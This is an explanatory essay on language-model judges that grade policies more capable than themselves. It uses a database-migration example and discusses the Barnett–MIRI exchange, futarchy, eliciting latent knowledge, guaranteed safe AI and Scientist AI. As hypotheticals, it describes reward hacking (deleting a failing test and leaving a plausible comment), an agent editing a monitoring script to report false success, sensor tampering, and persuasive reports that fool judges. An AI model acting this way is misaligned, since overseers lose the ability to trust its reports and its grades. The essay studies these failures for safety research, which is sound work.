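# Language-model judges of models more capable than themselves

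## Judges, policies and the gap between them

A language-model judge is a language model that reads another model's output and returns a score, a preference between two outputs, or a decision to accept or reject. The model that produces the output is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Developers adopted these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which mostly count how many words an output shares with a reference text, are of little use for open-ended answers. Judges now rank models, filter training data and supply the rewards used to train new models.

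This causes few problems when the judge is more capable than the model it grades. But developers also want to grade and train their strongest model, and they have no stronger model to judge it. Whether the verdicts are still good enough then depends on what the judge has to do and on what "good enough" means.

### The judging loop

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one without losing data or taking the shop offline, and gives it access to both databases. The agent, which is the policy here, reads the old table definitions, writes a migration script, tries it on a copy, fixes an error, runs it on the live system and writes a closing report. The trajectory is the record of these steps, including every tool call and its result. The judge receives the trajectory and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria: every row arrives, the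 tests pass, and the agent makes a backup before it deletes anything. The judge reasons through the criteria and gives a verdict, say 8 out of 10. A buyer comparing agents records the 8 as a grade. A developer training the agent uses it as a reward, and the training algorithm then makes the steps that led to it slightly more likely next time.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest version of this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under judgment, C is the context supplied with it (rubric, reference answers, examples) and ŷ is the verdict. The judge has only x, C and its own knowledge to go on. If the script scrambled the postcodes and no step in the trajectory printed one, this kind of judge cannot find out. The survey gives database records as one example of evidence such a judge cannot see, and it covers judges that can run queries or re-execute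 steps before they decide.

Verdicts come in two main formats. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-output judging, it sees one output and assigns a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between them. Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as models are added, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores can miss small differences and may change if a different judge is used. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order in which the outputs are presented. In a test on pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped only 65 percent of the time, and the other two judges were less consistent.

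Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the judge's verdict as a reward. The policy produces several outputs for a task, the judge scores or compares them, and training shifts the policy toward the ones the judge rated highly. Some developers use the judge's score directly, while others first train a separate reward model to imitate the judge's preferences and then train the policy against that model. In both cases, the judge replaces the human raters used in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

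Checking a judge's verdict requires ground truth, which is the correct label for the output, taken from an answer key, a test, a proof checker or a trusted expert. For the migration, it might come from an engineer's row-by-row comparison of the two databases. With ground truth, we can measure two success rates for a judge, which can differ a lot. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. If nine in ten migrations are sound, a judge that accepts everything is 90 percent accurate but has a true negative rate of zero.

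A small test by Zheng and colleagues shows how low the true negative rate can go. They gave GPT-4 the answers of two weak models to ten math questions, in both orders, and counted how often it called an incorrect answer correct. With the default prompt it did so in 14 of 20 cases, a true negative rate of 30 percent. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and including a reference solution in the prompt cut them to 3. Yet the same study reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. These results are compatible because agreeing with people about which chat answer is nicer is different from catching a wrong answer. The figures are dated, since they come from 2023 models, and the math test covers only twenty verdicts, but the reason for keeping the two rates apart still holds.

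### Three kinds of gap

The capability gap between a policy and its judge is how much better the policy performs a task than the judge does. Having both attempt the task directly measures this gap in solving ability. For example, the policy might be able to write a migration that keeps the old and new databases in sync while customers continue placing orders, while the judge's own migration would lose some of those orders. The judge may still assess the policy's script correctly, since checking work is sometimes easier than producing it, but it cannot check the script by writing its own and comparing the two.

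A judge may be as skilled as the agent at a task but have less foresight. Suppose the agent's migration script stores order numbers in a smaller integer type, which makes the new database faster, and the agent could work out that at the current rate of sales the numbers will run out in fourteen months. The judge could have written the same script, but it does not make that calculation. Every item on the rubric passes, so the script gets a high score. Having both models attempt the migration might not reveal the gap, because they might do equally well on the rubric.

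A policy can also win approval by persuading the judge. Suppose an agent's work fails a test, and its closing report explains, fluently and with line numbers, that the test is out of date. The judge accepts the work, but would have rejected a clumsier agent's work with the same failing test and a worse report. The outcome depends on how well the policy argues compared with how well the judge resists, which can differ from how the two compare at other tasks. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 misgraded some elementary problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was grading misled it. Those answers came from much weaker models that had not been trained to sway it. The researchers also padded 23 answers by rephrasing a list and inserting the copy above the original, which made the answers longer without adding anything new. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5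 were fooled by the padded version 91 percent of the time, GPT-4 about 9 percent. So a bad argument can mislead a judge even when the judge is as good as the policy at solving the problem, and it seems reasonable to worry more when the argument comes from a stronger model.

These gaps don't automatically carry over from one task to another. An agent that is much better than its judge at writing database code may be worse at data-protection law, and a rubric for moving customer records could well cover both. "More capable" therefore means little unless the task is specified. Capability is also distinct from access. If the agent queried the new database and the judge saw only a transcript, a much stronger judge might make the same mistake, and the remedy is to let the judge run queries.

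### Barnett's argument and the replies

The examples so far have mostly involved facts, such as rows, tests and integers, but nobody can write out in full what the shop wants. It would not want the agent to email every customer a password in plain text to save time, for example, or to delete a rival team's tables to free up disk space. The judge fills in what the rubric omits, using whatever sense of good and bad results it picked up in training. In RLAIF, the judge, including its mistakes, is therefore part of the specification of what the developers value.

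Whether language models are fit for that role became a public argument in October 2023. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for holding that advanced AI is extremely hard to align with human interests. Their circle had long discussed a "value identification problem", which one of their reference pages defined as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". On Barnett's reading, they had expected this to be hard because human values are complicated and difficult to write as a formula.

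Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had already gone a good part of the way toward an adequate "human value function", where adequate meant about as good as people. It generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He distinguished this from the weaker claim that the model understands human values internally, since a model that merely understands them might lie about an outcome or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its assessments openly, in text, on request, and Barnett put their fidelity near that of an average human. He argued that one could soon ask a multimodal model whether an outcome is good or bad and use the answer as the value function. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that a policy trained on such a function would come to care.

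Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He said the hard part is getting the right thing into an AI's preferences, and that good prediction helps with that about as much as smooth ball bearings help build a perpetual motion machine. Soares likewise said his earlier writing had warned that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Barnett answered, with some justification, that this missed his thesis, since he had explicitly granted that nobody at MIRI doubted machines would understand those intentions.

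The quality of a judge's verdicts can be assessed separately from the preferences a policy acquires by training on them, and the verdicts have to be good first. Other replies concern the verdicts themselves. Barnett accepted a summary of his position as "we now have a very short message pointing to roughly human values", the message being a line of code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. A commenter objected that a line of code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks that solves anything. The objection has some force against a general theory of alignment but less against RLAIF, because no one can phone strangers several million times during a training run. Someone in the thread raised cheap bulk judgments as a possible benefit of human-level moral reasoning in machines. Barnett declined to base his argument on this benefit, though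 it is most of the appeal for developers who train on verdicts.

Another commenter accepted that GPT-4 was "pretty good" but argued that a good outcome requires a much higher standard, which rises with the capability and influence of the system being judged. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better moral judgment than humans have, and asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would really destroy the world. But he conceded that overseeing superhuman systems was still an unsolved problem, partly because a human-level specification of values might produce "weird bugs" when optimized to the extreme.

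The most important reply is that recognizing a good outcome differs from recognizing an action that leads to one. The closest thing to a source for this point is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user can specify. The user, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks for her to be far from the building's center, and the device blows the building up. Anyone can see that the result is bad. To rule it out in advance, though, a person has to foresee the death and forbid whatever leads to it, and no one can picture every path to a goal. A powerful enough device will take a path that no human would think of. In a foreword added in 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that the essay is about how much has to go into an AI's values, not about what an AI could fail to predict. Applying the argument to a weak judge therefore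 goes beyond its stated purpose, although it fits that case rather well.

Barnett's proposal takes outcomes as its input. So did the formulation he quoted from MIRI's side, a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe, supplied by a superintelligence, and returns its value. The judge in the migration example gets only a script and a log. It has to supply the facts as well as the values, because it must forecast an action's results before it can score them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, described in the comments how the proposal would work in practice, with a language model grading the immediate results of an agent's attempts and the agent training on the grades. Barnett agreed, with caveats, that this was basically what he had in mind, and gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction. The immediate results of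 the migration are excellent. If someone told the judge that the shop would be unable to take orders fourteen months later, it would surely call that bad, as GPT-4 would have in 2023. Barnett therefore looks largely right that models can score outcomes described to them in words. His evidence doesn't show that they can forecast those outcomes, and better models will not automatically close that part of the gap, because the policies they judge are getting better at forecasting too.

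### What counts as adequate

A judge that is "about as good as humans" may be adequate for some uses of its verdicts but not for others, so we distinguish three levels of "adequate".

A judge is *right on average* if its verdicts match ground truth on a large share of a fixed set of outputs, regardless of which ones it gets wrong. Ordinary accuracy measures this. Being right on average is enough for a first look at work that someone will check again.

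A judge is *good enough to rank models* if the order of its scores matches the true order. Let t be the true positive rate, f the share of incorrect outputs that the judge wrongly accepts (one minus the true negative rate) and p the share of a model's outputs that are correct. The model's score is the share of its outputs that the judge accepts, which is f + p(t − f). If t exceeds f, and both are the same for every model, a better model gets a higher score, so given enough samples a judge can rank models correctly even if it often misjudges individual outputs. But errors that favor one model can reverse the ranking. Suppose agent A gets 70 percent of its migrations right and agent B 60 percent, and the judge accepts 90 percent of the correct ones from either. If it also accepts 10 percent of A's failures but 50 percent of B's, because B writes more convincing reports, A scores 66 percent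 and B scores 74 percent. The judge ranks the worse agent first even though, over equal numbers of migrations from each agent, 82 percent of its verdicts are correct.

A judge is *good enough to train on* if a policy trained to raise its verdicts gets better at the task. This is the most demanding of the three standards because training moves the policy's outputs toward whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake. Gaining reward that way without doing the intended task better is reward hacking. Kokotajlo gave an extreme case in the thread under Barnett's essay, in which a policy comes across a plainly harmful piece of text that the judge scores highly, and produces that text from then on. David Scott Krueger, another commenter, added that the same system might be safe as a chatbot and unsafe as a robot, since a richer set of possible actions offers more ways to exploit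 any difference between its values and ours. Training does not always copy a judge's mistakes, and a strong model can end up better than the weaker model whose labels it learned from. But a low error rate at the start is little guarantee that the policy will improve. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one bad migration in a hundred, always the sort in which the agent deleted the failing test and left a plausible comment in its place. That judge would be very good for ranking today's agents, but an agent in training that tried this a few times would be rewarded each time, giving it every incentive to continue.

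## Splitting a verdict into predicted consequences and a score for them

A judge that approves a bad migration may have failed to foresee the damage, or it may have foreseen the damage and scored it too leniently. The verdict is the same either way. The difference matters most when the policy is more capable than the judge, because a developer might then have a stronger model predict the consequences and leave only the scoring to the judge.

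Decision theory writes the value of an action as

V(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is a number for how good that outcome would be. Estimating P is consequence prediction, and assigning U is outcome scoring. A judge has its own version of each, P_J and U_J, so its verdict is V_J(a) = Σ P_J(o|a) U_J(o). Subtract the true value from the judge's, add and subtract Σ P_J U, and the judge's error becomes

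V_J − V = Σ (P_J − P) U + Σ P_J (U_J − U)

The sum containing P_J − P is the prediction error, and the sum containing U_J − U is the value error. They can have opposite signs and cancel. The value error also depends on the judge's own probabilities. If a judge badly misjudges how good or bad an outcome is but considers that outcome impossible, the mistake adds nothing to the value error until someone corrects the judge's forecast.

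Suppose the agent proposes to skip the backup. A successful migration is worth +1 and losing the data is worth −20. The true risk of loss is 10 percent, so the plan's value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. The judge scores both outcomes correctly but puts the risk at 1 percent, so it values the plan at 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−20) = +0.79. A slower plan with a backup is worth 0.5, which the judge estimates correctly. Its error about the risk alone therefore leads it to prefer the plan that is worse by 1.6.

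Another judge could estimate the risk correctly at 10 percent and still reach 0.79 by scoring data loss at −1.1 instead of −20. Nobody could tell from the verdict alone whether a judge needs to learn how often such scripts fail or how much harm losing customer records would do to the shop.

With these values, the judge's forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. Skipping the backup beats the safe plan only if the risk is below about 2.4 percent, so a judge that guessed 3 percent would be badly wrong but still choose correctly. But the threshold falls as the stakes rise. If data loss were scored −200, the threshold would be about 0.25 percent, and few judges of any kind can tell a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent.

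Splitting the verdict is appealing because developers can check the forecasts against what happens and the scores against what people say they want. Some philosophers doubt that forecasts and scores can be separated so neatly. Several proposals nevertheless rely on the split, and they have different problems.

### Predicting what an action would cause

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed splitting the verdict on national policies. Elected representatives would define and manage a measure of national welfare, perhaps GDP adjusted for things like health, leisure and inequality. Speculators would bet on how high that measure would be with and without a proposed policy, and the policy would become law if market prices clearly implied that it would raise welfare. If the government didn't adopt the policy, the organizers would cancel the bets that assumed its adoption and return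 the money.

Forecasters here are scored by the money they win or lose, and bad ones eventually stop betting, so voters can set the goals without understanding the policies. Hanson cites some encouraging precedents, including racetrack odds that improve on experts' predictions and betting markets that beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. But those markets were used to forecast events that happened regardless of the forecast. When a market is used to choose between policies, the rejected policy is never carried out, so nobody can score the forecast of its results.

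The policy it adopts has a subtler problem. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that conditional bets estimate P(A|B), the chance of A given that B happens, while a decision needs P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. People with high vitamin D levels die at about 56 percent of the rate of people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner and smoke less. The price of a bet on their survival should reflect all these differences, so it would be a poor guide to whether to take the vitamin.

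The same confusion could give the migration judge its wrong number. Suppose a large archive of past migrations shows data loss in 1 percent of the runs without a backup, because agents mostly skipped backups on tiny databases where little could go wrong. A model trained on the archive would correctly predict that 1 percent of such runs lose data, but that rate would be wrong for what would happen if the agent skipped the backup on this shop's large database. Recording the size of each database would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with causes that nobody thought to record.

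The problem remains when the market makes the decision. Dynomight imagines a market on two coins that flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays a dollar for heads. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes should pay far more for B. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, the market flips A, and they get their money back. Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, set up this market, and according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon bid coin B up to 90 percent.

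Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in such a market are badly biased, and attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, and holding the market right before the decision. If the decision date is uncertain, he would include "wait" as an option in each market. This seems a good answer to the coin example, although it requires knowing who has the relevant information and getting them to trade on it.

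Hanson also notes that random decisions remove the bias. A developer could do this with little loss by having agents skip backups at random on copies of databases. On live customer data, each trial leaves the shop 1.6 worse off on average than the safe plan would. Rare harms also take many trials to show up. If the true risk is 10 percent, there is a 12 percent chance that twenty runs without a backup all succeed.

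Predictions can also be wrong because someone has deliberately distorted them. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post about markets that judge proposals by their effect on a digital token, describes ways a proposer can raise the token's price conditional on approval without creating matching value. The defenses it proposes need human reviewers. A policy is in a similar position to the proposer when it writes the closing report that a predictor uses to make its forecast, and training could teach the policy to exploit that position.

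### When the action changes the measurement

Futarchy also depends on measuring outcomes honestly. Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, calls for the agencies that measure welfare to have enough redundancy and monitoring to deter most corruption. That is reasonable for a statistics office, but harder to achieve when the agent being judged may find a way around the monitoring that no one has thought of.

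Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) start from this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Developers can easily score the predictor by comparing its predictions with the actual footage. But some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show pleasant footage during a catastrophe, and the predictor still gets an excellent score for correctly predicting that footage.

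In the migration, the agent might edit the monitoring script so that it prints "all rows present" whatever the database contains. A predictor trained on the script's output would correctly forecast that line. To do so, it probably has to represent the edit somewhere in its internal computation, and the report uses "knows", in quotation marks, for this kind of representation. The problem is to extract the information about the edit from the predictor.

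One approach is to train a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language. The standard illustration is a diamond in a guarded room. People judge simple situations where they can tell whether the diamond is still there, and the reporter learns to match their answers. At least two different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the predicted footage. The two agree whenever the footage is accurate. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the footage looking normal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

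More labels of the same kind don't help, because the people providing them are also fooled in the cases that would separate the two reporters. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one possible fix, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a random seed to pick a possible world that fits the footage, then describes that world. Its answers would vary a lot but carry no information about the tampering.

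This result is a problem for using a strong predictor to help a weak judge. If the weak judge supplies the reporter's training labels, a human simulator becomes a judge simulator. It outputs what the judge would have predicted anyway, so the judge's own foresight still limits the verdict.

### Outcomes that the description leaves out

Even a monitor that no agent can edit reports only what someone chose to monitor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers specify these choices mathematically. Its approach has three components: a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which describes the effects that people would accept; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't. The world model predicts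 consequences and the specification replaces U, but it must be possible to satisfy the specification completely, so that a system has no reason to keep pushing for more.

The paper grades possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. An ordinary language-model judge with a rubric would score low. Its specification is natural-language text interpreted by a black box, which is level 2 of 7, and it often has no explicit world model, which is level 0. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above out of 10. At level 8, developers know how much of the space of possible situations their tests don't cover. At level 9, they have a sound bound on the probability of failure.

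All of this is relative to the world model, so it depends on how developers check that model. They could, for example, have human experts audit it, test whether a learned model assigns enough probability to models that scientists have proposed, or, most ambitiously, formally prove that the model is a sound abstraction of physics. Even a small chance of error adds up over time. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1 percent a day, that lower bound falls to about 65 percent for a guarantee covering the fourteen months until the shop's order numbers run out.

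In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the migration, an AI translates a program from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain classes of security holes. The world model consists of assumptions about the program's inputs and about what an attacker can do. A similar proof that every customer record arrives unchanged would be much stronger evidence than a judge's 8 out of 10. But even with a valid proof, the shop could still run out of order numbers, because the specification covers only existing records.

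Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgments in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimizes for it, so a specification for a strong planner may have to be very accurate. To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second reply is less reassuring when the judge is weaker than the policy, because it gives reason to think that the policy could have such a model, but not that the judge or a human auditor could check it.

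The learned version of this program is at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to partial successes, such as learned models with a measurable abstraction error, but still describes as a vision learned world models that can be formally analyzed. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, that a model's predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through the observations, the evaluation of predicted states, or the execution of the plan.

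### A predictor with no stake in the answer

A predictor may also influence what it predicts. For example, if training rewards long-run accuracy, a good strategy might be to make the world more predictable. Some forecasts are also self-fulfilling, which lets the predictor choose among several that would all come true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding these problems with "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. It could act as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and rejecting the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. People would still make the value judgments by choosing the rule and the threshold.

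*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and a set of prior beliefs. Before training, most text in the dataset is rewritten as a record of someone saying something. "The engineer wrote that the script is safe" goes in as an observation, while "the script is safe" is a separate hidden variable whose probability the predictor has to estimate. This is meant to let operators ask whether the script is safe rather than what an engineer would say about it, a distinction the human simulator does not make. Opinions about values also go in as records that somebody holds them. The paper does not guarantee that the system would converge on moral truth, so U has to come from somewhere else.

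The training process never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Operators can still ask what would follow if they released a particular answer, and the system treats the release as an intervention, like the do(B) in Dynomight's argument. The question therefore has the right form, but the quality of the answer depends on how well the predictor has learned what causes what. The 2025 proposal adds that a question with an impossible premise has no defined answer, because the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero. Its guardrail would reject such questions, as well as questions with a very improbable premise if harm could result. This is prudent, but a much more capable policy may often propose things that look very improbable to its overseer.

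The guardrail in the 2026 version compares an action's risk with the risk of abstaining, using log-odds. Suppose leaving the old database alone has a 1 percent risk of data loss. If the predictor correctly puts the risk of skipping the backup at 10 percent, the difference in log-odds is ln(0.1/0.9) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 2.4, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks the plan. If the predictor wrongly puts the risk at 1 percent, the difference is zero and the guardrail allows the plan.

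The safety theorem in the 2026 paper does not cover that mistake. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with similar training loss at initialization, and C is the most that training could increase this share. The paper argues that both are small, because the harms it considers would require a predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that pattern. It explicitly excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. In the migration example, an ordinary mistake is enough to lose the records. The paper also says that eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved, and it gives requirements for converting text into records but no finished algorithm.

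### Keeping the verdict whole

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the latent-knowledge report, had proposed a very different design in 2014, an approval-directed agent that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. The agent predicts ratings, and developers can score its predictions against the ratings the overseer actually gives to a sample of actions. Developers don't have to write down U for states of the world or get an honest description of the future from a machine.

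An approval-directed agent avoids some of the trouble with sensors. A planner that searches for good footage has a reason to tamper with the camera, whereas an approval-directed agent has one only if the overseer would approve of the tampering or fail to notice what the action does. But foresight can affect the agent's choice only through the overseer's rating. If the overseer thinks skipping the backup carries a 1 percent risk, the agent skips it, even if its own estimate is 10 percent. Christiano hoped that the overseer could get help from other agents when evaluating an action, so that the ratings would improve as the agents did.

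Most judges in RLAIF resemble Christiano's overseer, except that they don't deliberate for long. They return only V_J, so nobody sees P_J or U_J. MONA, a more recent training method, also relies on an overseer's foresight in place of rewards from later outcomes. A developer can partly make the split by asking the judge to list the possible outcomes, with a probability and a score for each, and then doing the multiplication in code. An engineer can object to a listed 1 percent chance of data loss more easily than to a bare 8 out of 10. The list might still be a rationalization of a verdict the judge had already reached, and it will omit any outcome the judge didn't think of.

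### How well language models predict consequences

Whether this works depends on how good the forecasts are. ForecastBench, the best-known test for world events, asks models and people about events that have not happened yet. It uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Extrapolating the trend, it expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. These figures are more than a year old and predate the current models.

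Models had already passed human experts at predicting experimental results. Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings, and asked which was real. The models averaged 81 percent and the experts 63 percent. The task is fairly close to a judge's, since the model is given the method and has to say what it led to. But picking the true result from two candidates is easier than thinking of the possible results, and much of the work in judging the migration is thinking of data loss at all.

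*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models and human experts could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and gave it a tool for finding related papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64 percent of the time, while human experts were right 49 percent of the time, which is about chance. On the full test set, it was right 77 percent of the time. o3, a stronger general model at the time, did no better than chance without this training, even when it could consult the same papers. General capability therefore does not guarantee skill at forecasting consequences, and a developer who wants that skill may have to train a model on past results.

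These results are weak evidence that a judge can forecast what a stronger policy's actions will do. The test questions come from news, markets and published research, and nobody selected them because a particular forecaster gets them wrong. A policy in training comes close to selecting for its judge's errors when it searches for actions that the judge will approve.

Average scores also hide the kind of error that matters in the migration. If the true risk is 10 percent, a forecaster that always predicts 1 percent has an expected Brier score only (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 worse than one that always predicts 10 percent. That is less than half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025, yet the 10 percent forecast would lead the judge to back up the data and the 1 percent forecast would lead it to skip the backup. To find out whether a predictor is good enough for this decision,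 a developer would have to test it on many migrations without backups and check whether its estimates fall above or below 2.4 percent.

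## Whether facts and values separate cleanly in a verdict

Futarchy, guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI all assign forecasting to one party and valuing to another. This works only if someone can settle the factual part of a verdict without settling the value part. The migration seems to meet this condition, because the chance of losing customer records depends on scripts and databases, while the shop decides how much the loss matters. Philosophers and decision theorists have raised several objections to the split. None of them rules it out, but they change what a developer should ask a predictor for.

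### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Few rubrics mention only rows and tests. Suppose the shop adds the line "the agent does nothing reckless with customer data". Philosophers call "reckless" a thick concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying a thick concept seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate a thing with little description of it. Bernard Williams described thick concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. A person can be mistaken about whether an agent was reckless, and calling it reckless normally gives a reason to stop it.

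Hilary Putnam used "cruel" as an example to argue against the idea that every statement is either factual or evaluative. A historian can write that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion, which looks like an ordinary causal explanation but also condemns the king. A predictor could use "reckless" in a similar way, since reckless agents probably lose more data.

The predictor can handle the descriptive part of "reckless" and leave the disapproval to the judge only if the two can be separated. John McDowell doubted that they can, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls the disentangling argument. If they could, a person with no idea why anybody objects to recklessness could still learn which acts the word covers and apply it to new ones. But skipping a backup, testing on the live database late on a Friday and leaving a customer table in a shared folder have very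 little in common physically. People who care about the customers group these acts together because they see the same fault in each, and someone without that concern wouldn't know which other acts to include.

In the classic reply, R. M. Hare held that a thick word combines a description with an attitude, so people with different attitudes can still agree on the description. Simon Blackburn stressed that the attitude can change with the speaker and tone of voice. "Cautious", for example, can be praise or a complaint.

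Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, give a more careful version of this reply. They defend the older view that a few thin concepts are enough to express every moral judgment, and they offer two patterns for translating thick words. Some words mean that a thing is good or bad because it has properties of a general type, without specifying which. Others have a thin evaluation inside the description. Courage, for instance, involves accepting a risk to oneself for the sake of goods that outweigh it. "Reckless" fits this second pattern rather well, because a reckless agent takes a risk that is too large for what it stands to gain. Facts and values still separate within the word's meaning, since a predictor can estimate the risk and the hours saved, and the judge can decide whether the trade was worth it.

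The reply is less useful for a word like "demeaning". If nobody can list the properties that make a message to customers demeaning, nobody can tell the predictor what to report. The encyclopedia's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* considers what would follow if no wholly non-evaluative expression could cover exactly the same cases as a thick term. A language model can partly get around this, since it has read many uses of the word and can probably predict whether people would apply it to a new message. Williams allowed that an insightful observer could make such predictions without sharing the values of the people observed. But these are predictions of people's evaluations, so a predictor that gets a hard case wrong has misjudged what people value, and the developer would have filed that mistake under P.

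Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford entry, proposes that the evaluation isn't part of a thick word's meaning, and that listeners infer it from how people normally use the word. His best evidence comes from people who reject the values behind a word. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display won't call a show "lewd", but will be almost as reluctant to say that it was *not* lewd, because giving either answer seems to mean accepting a prudish standard. Negation normally cancels what a word means, so if the evaluation were part of the meaning of "lewd", we would expect "not lewd" to cancel it too.

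If Väyrynen is right, a predictor could apply thick words such as "reckless" as plain descriptions. Someone would still have to decide where description ends and evaluation begins, and this matters a good deal when the predictor is stronger than the judge. If the developer lets the predictor decide which plans are reckless, the predictor is already making some of the value judgments that the developer meant to keep for the judge.

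### How sure is sure enough

A question with no loaded words in it can still require a value judgment if the answer has to be yes or no. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of all science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept or reject one, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

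A judge that flags harmful actions faces the same decision. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L_false alarm the loss from flagging a harmless action, and L_miss the loss from letting a harmful one through. Flagging has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false alarm, and letting the action through has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Flagging is therefore better when

p > L_false alarm / (L_false alarm + L_miss)

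If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, the judge should flag anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. The 2.4 percent threshold for skipping the backup comes from the same formula, with a loss of 0.5 for an unnecessary backup and 20.5 for lost data.

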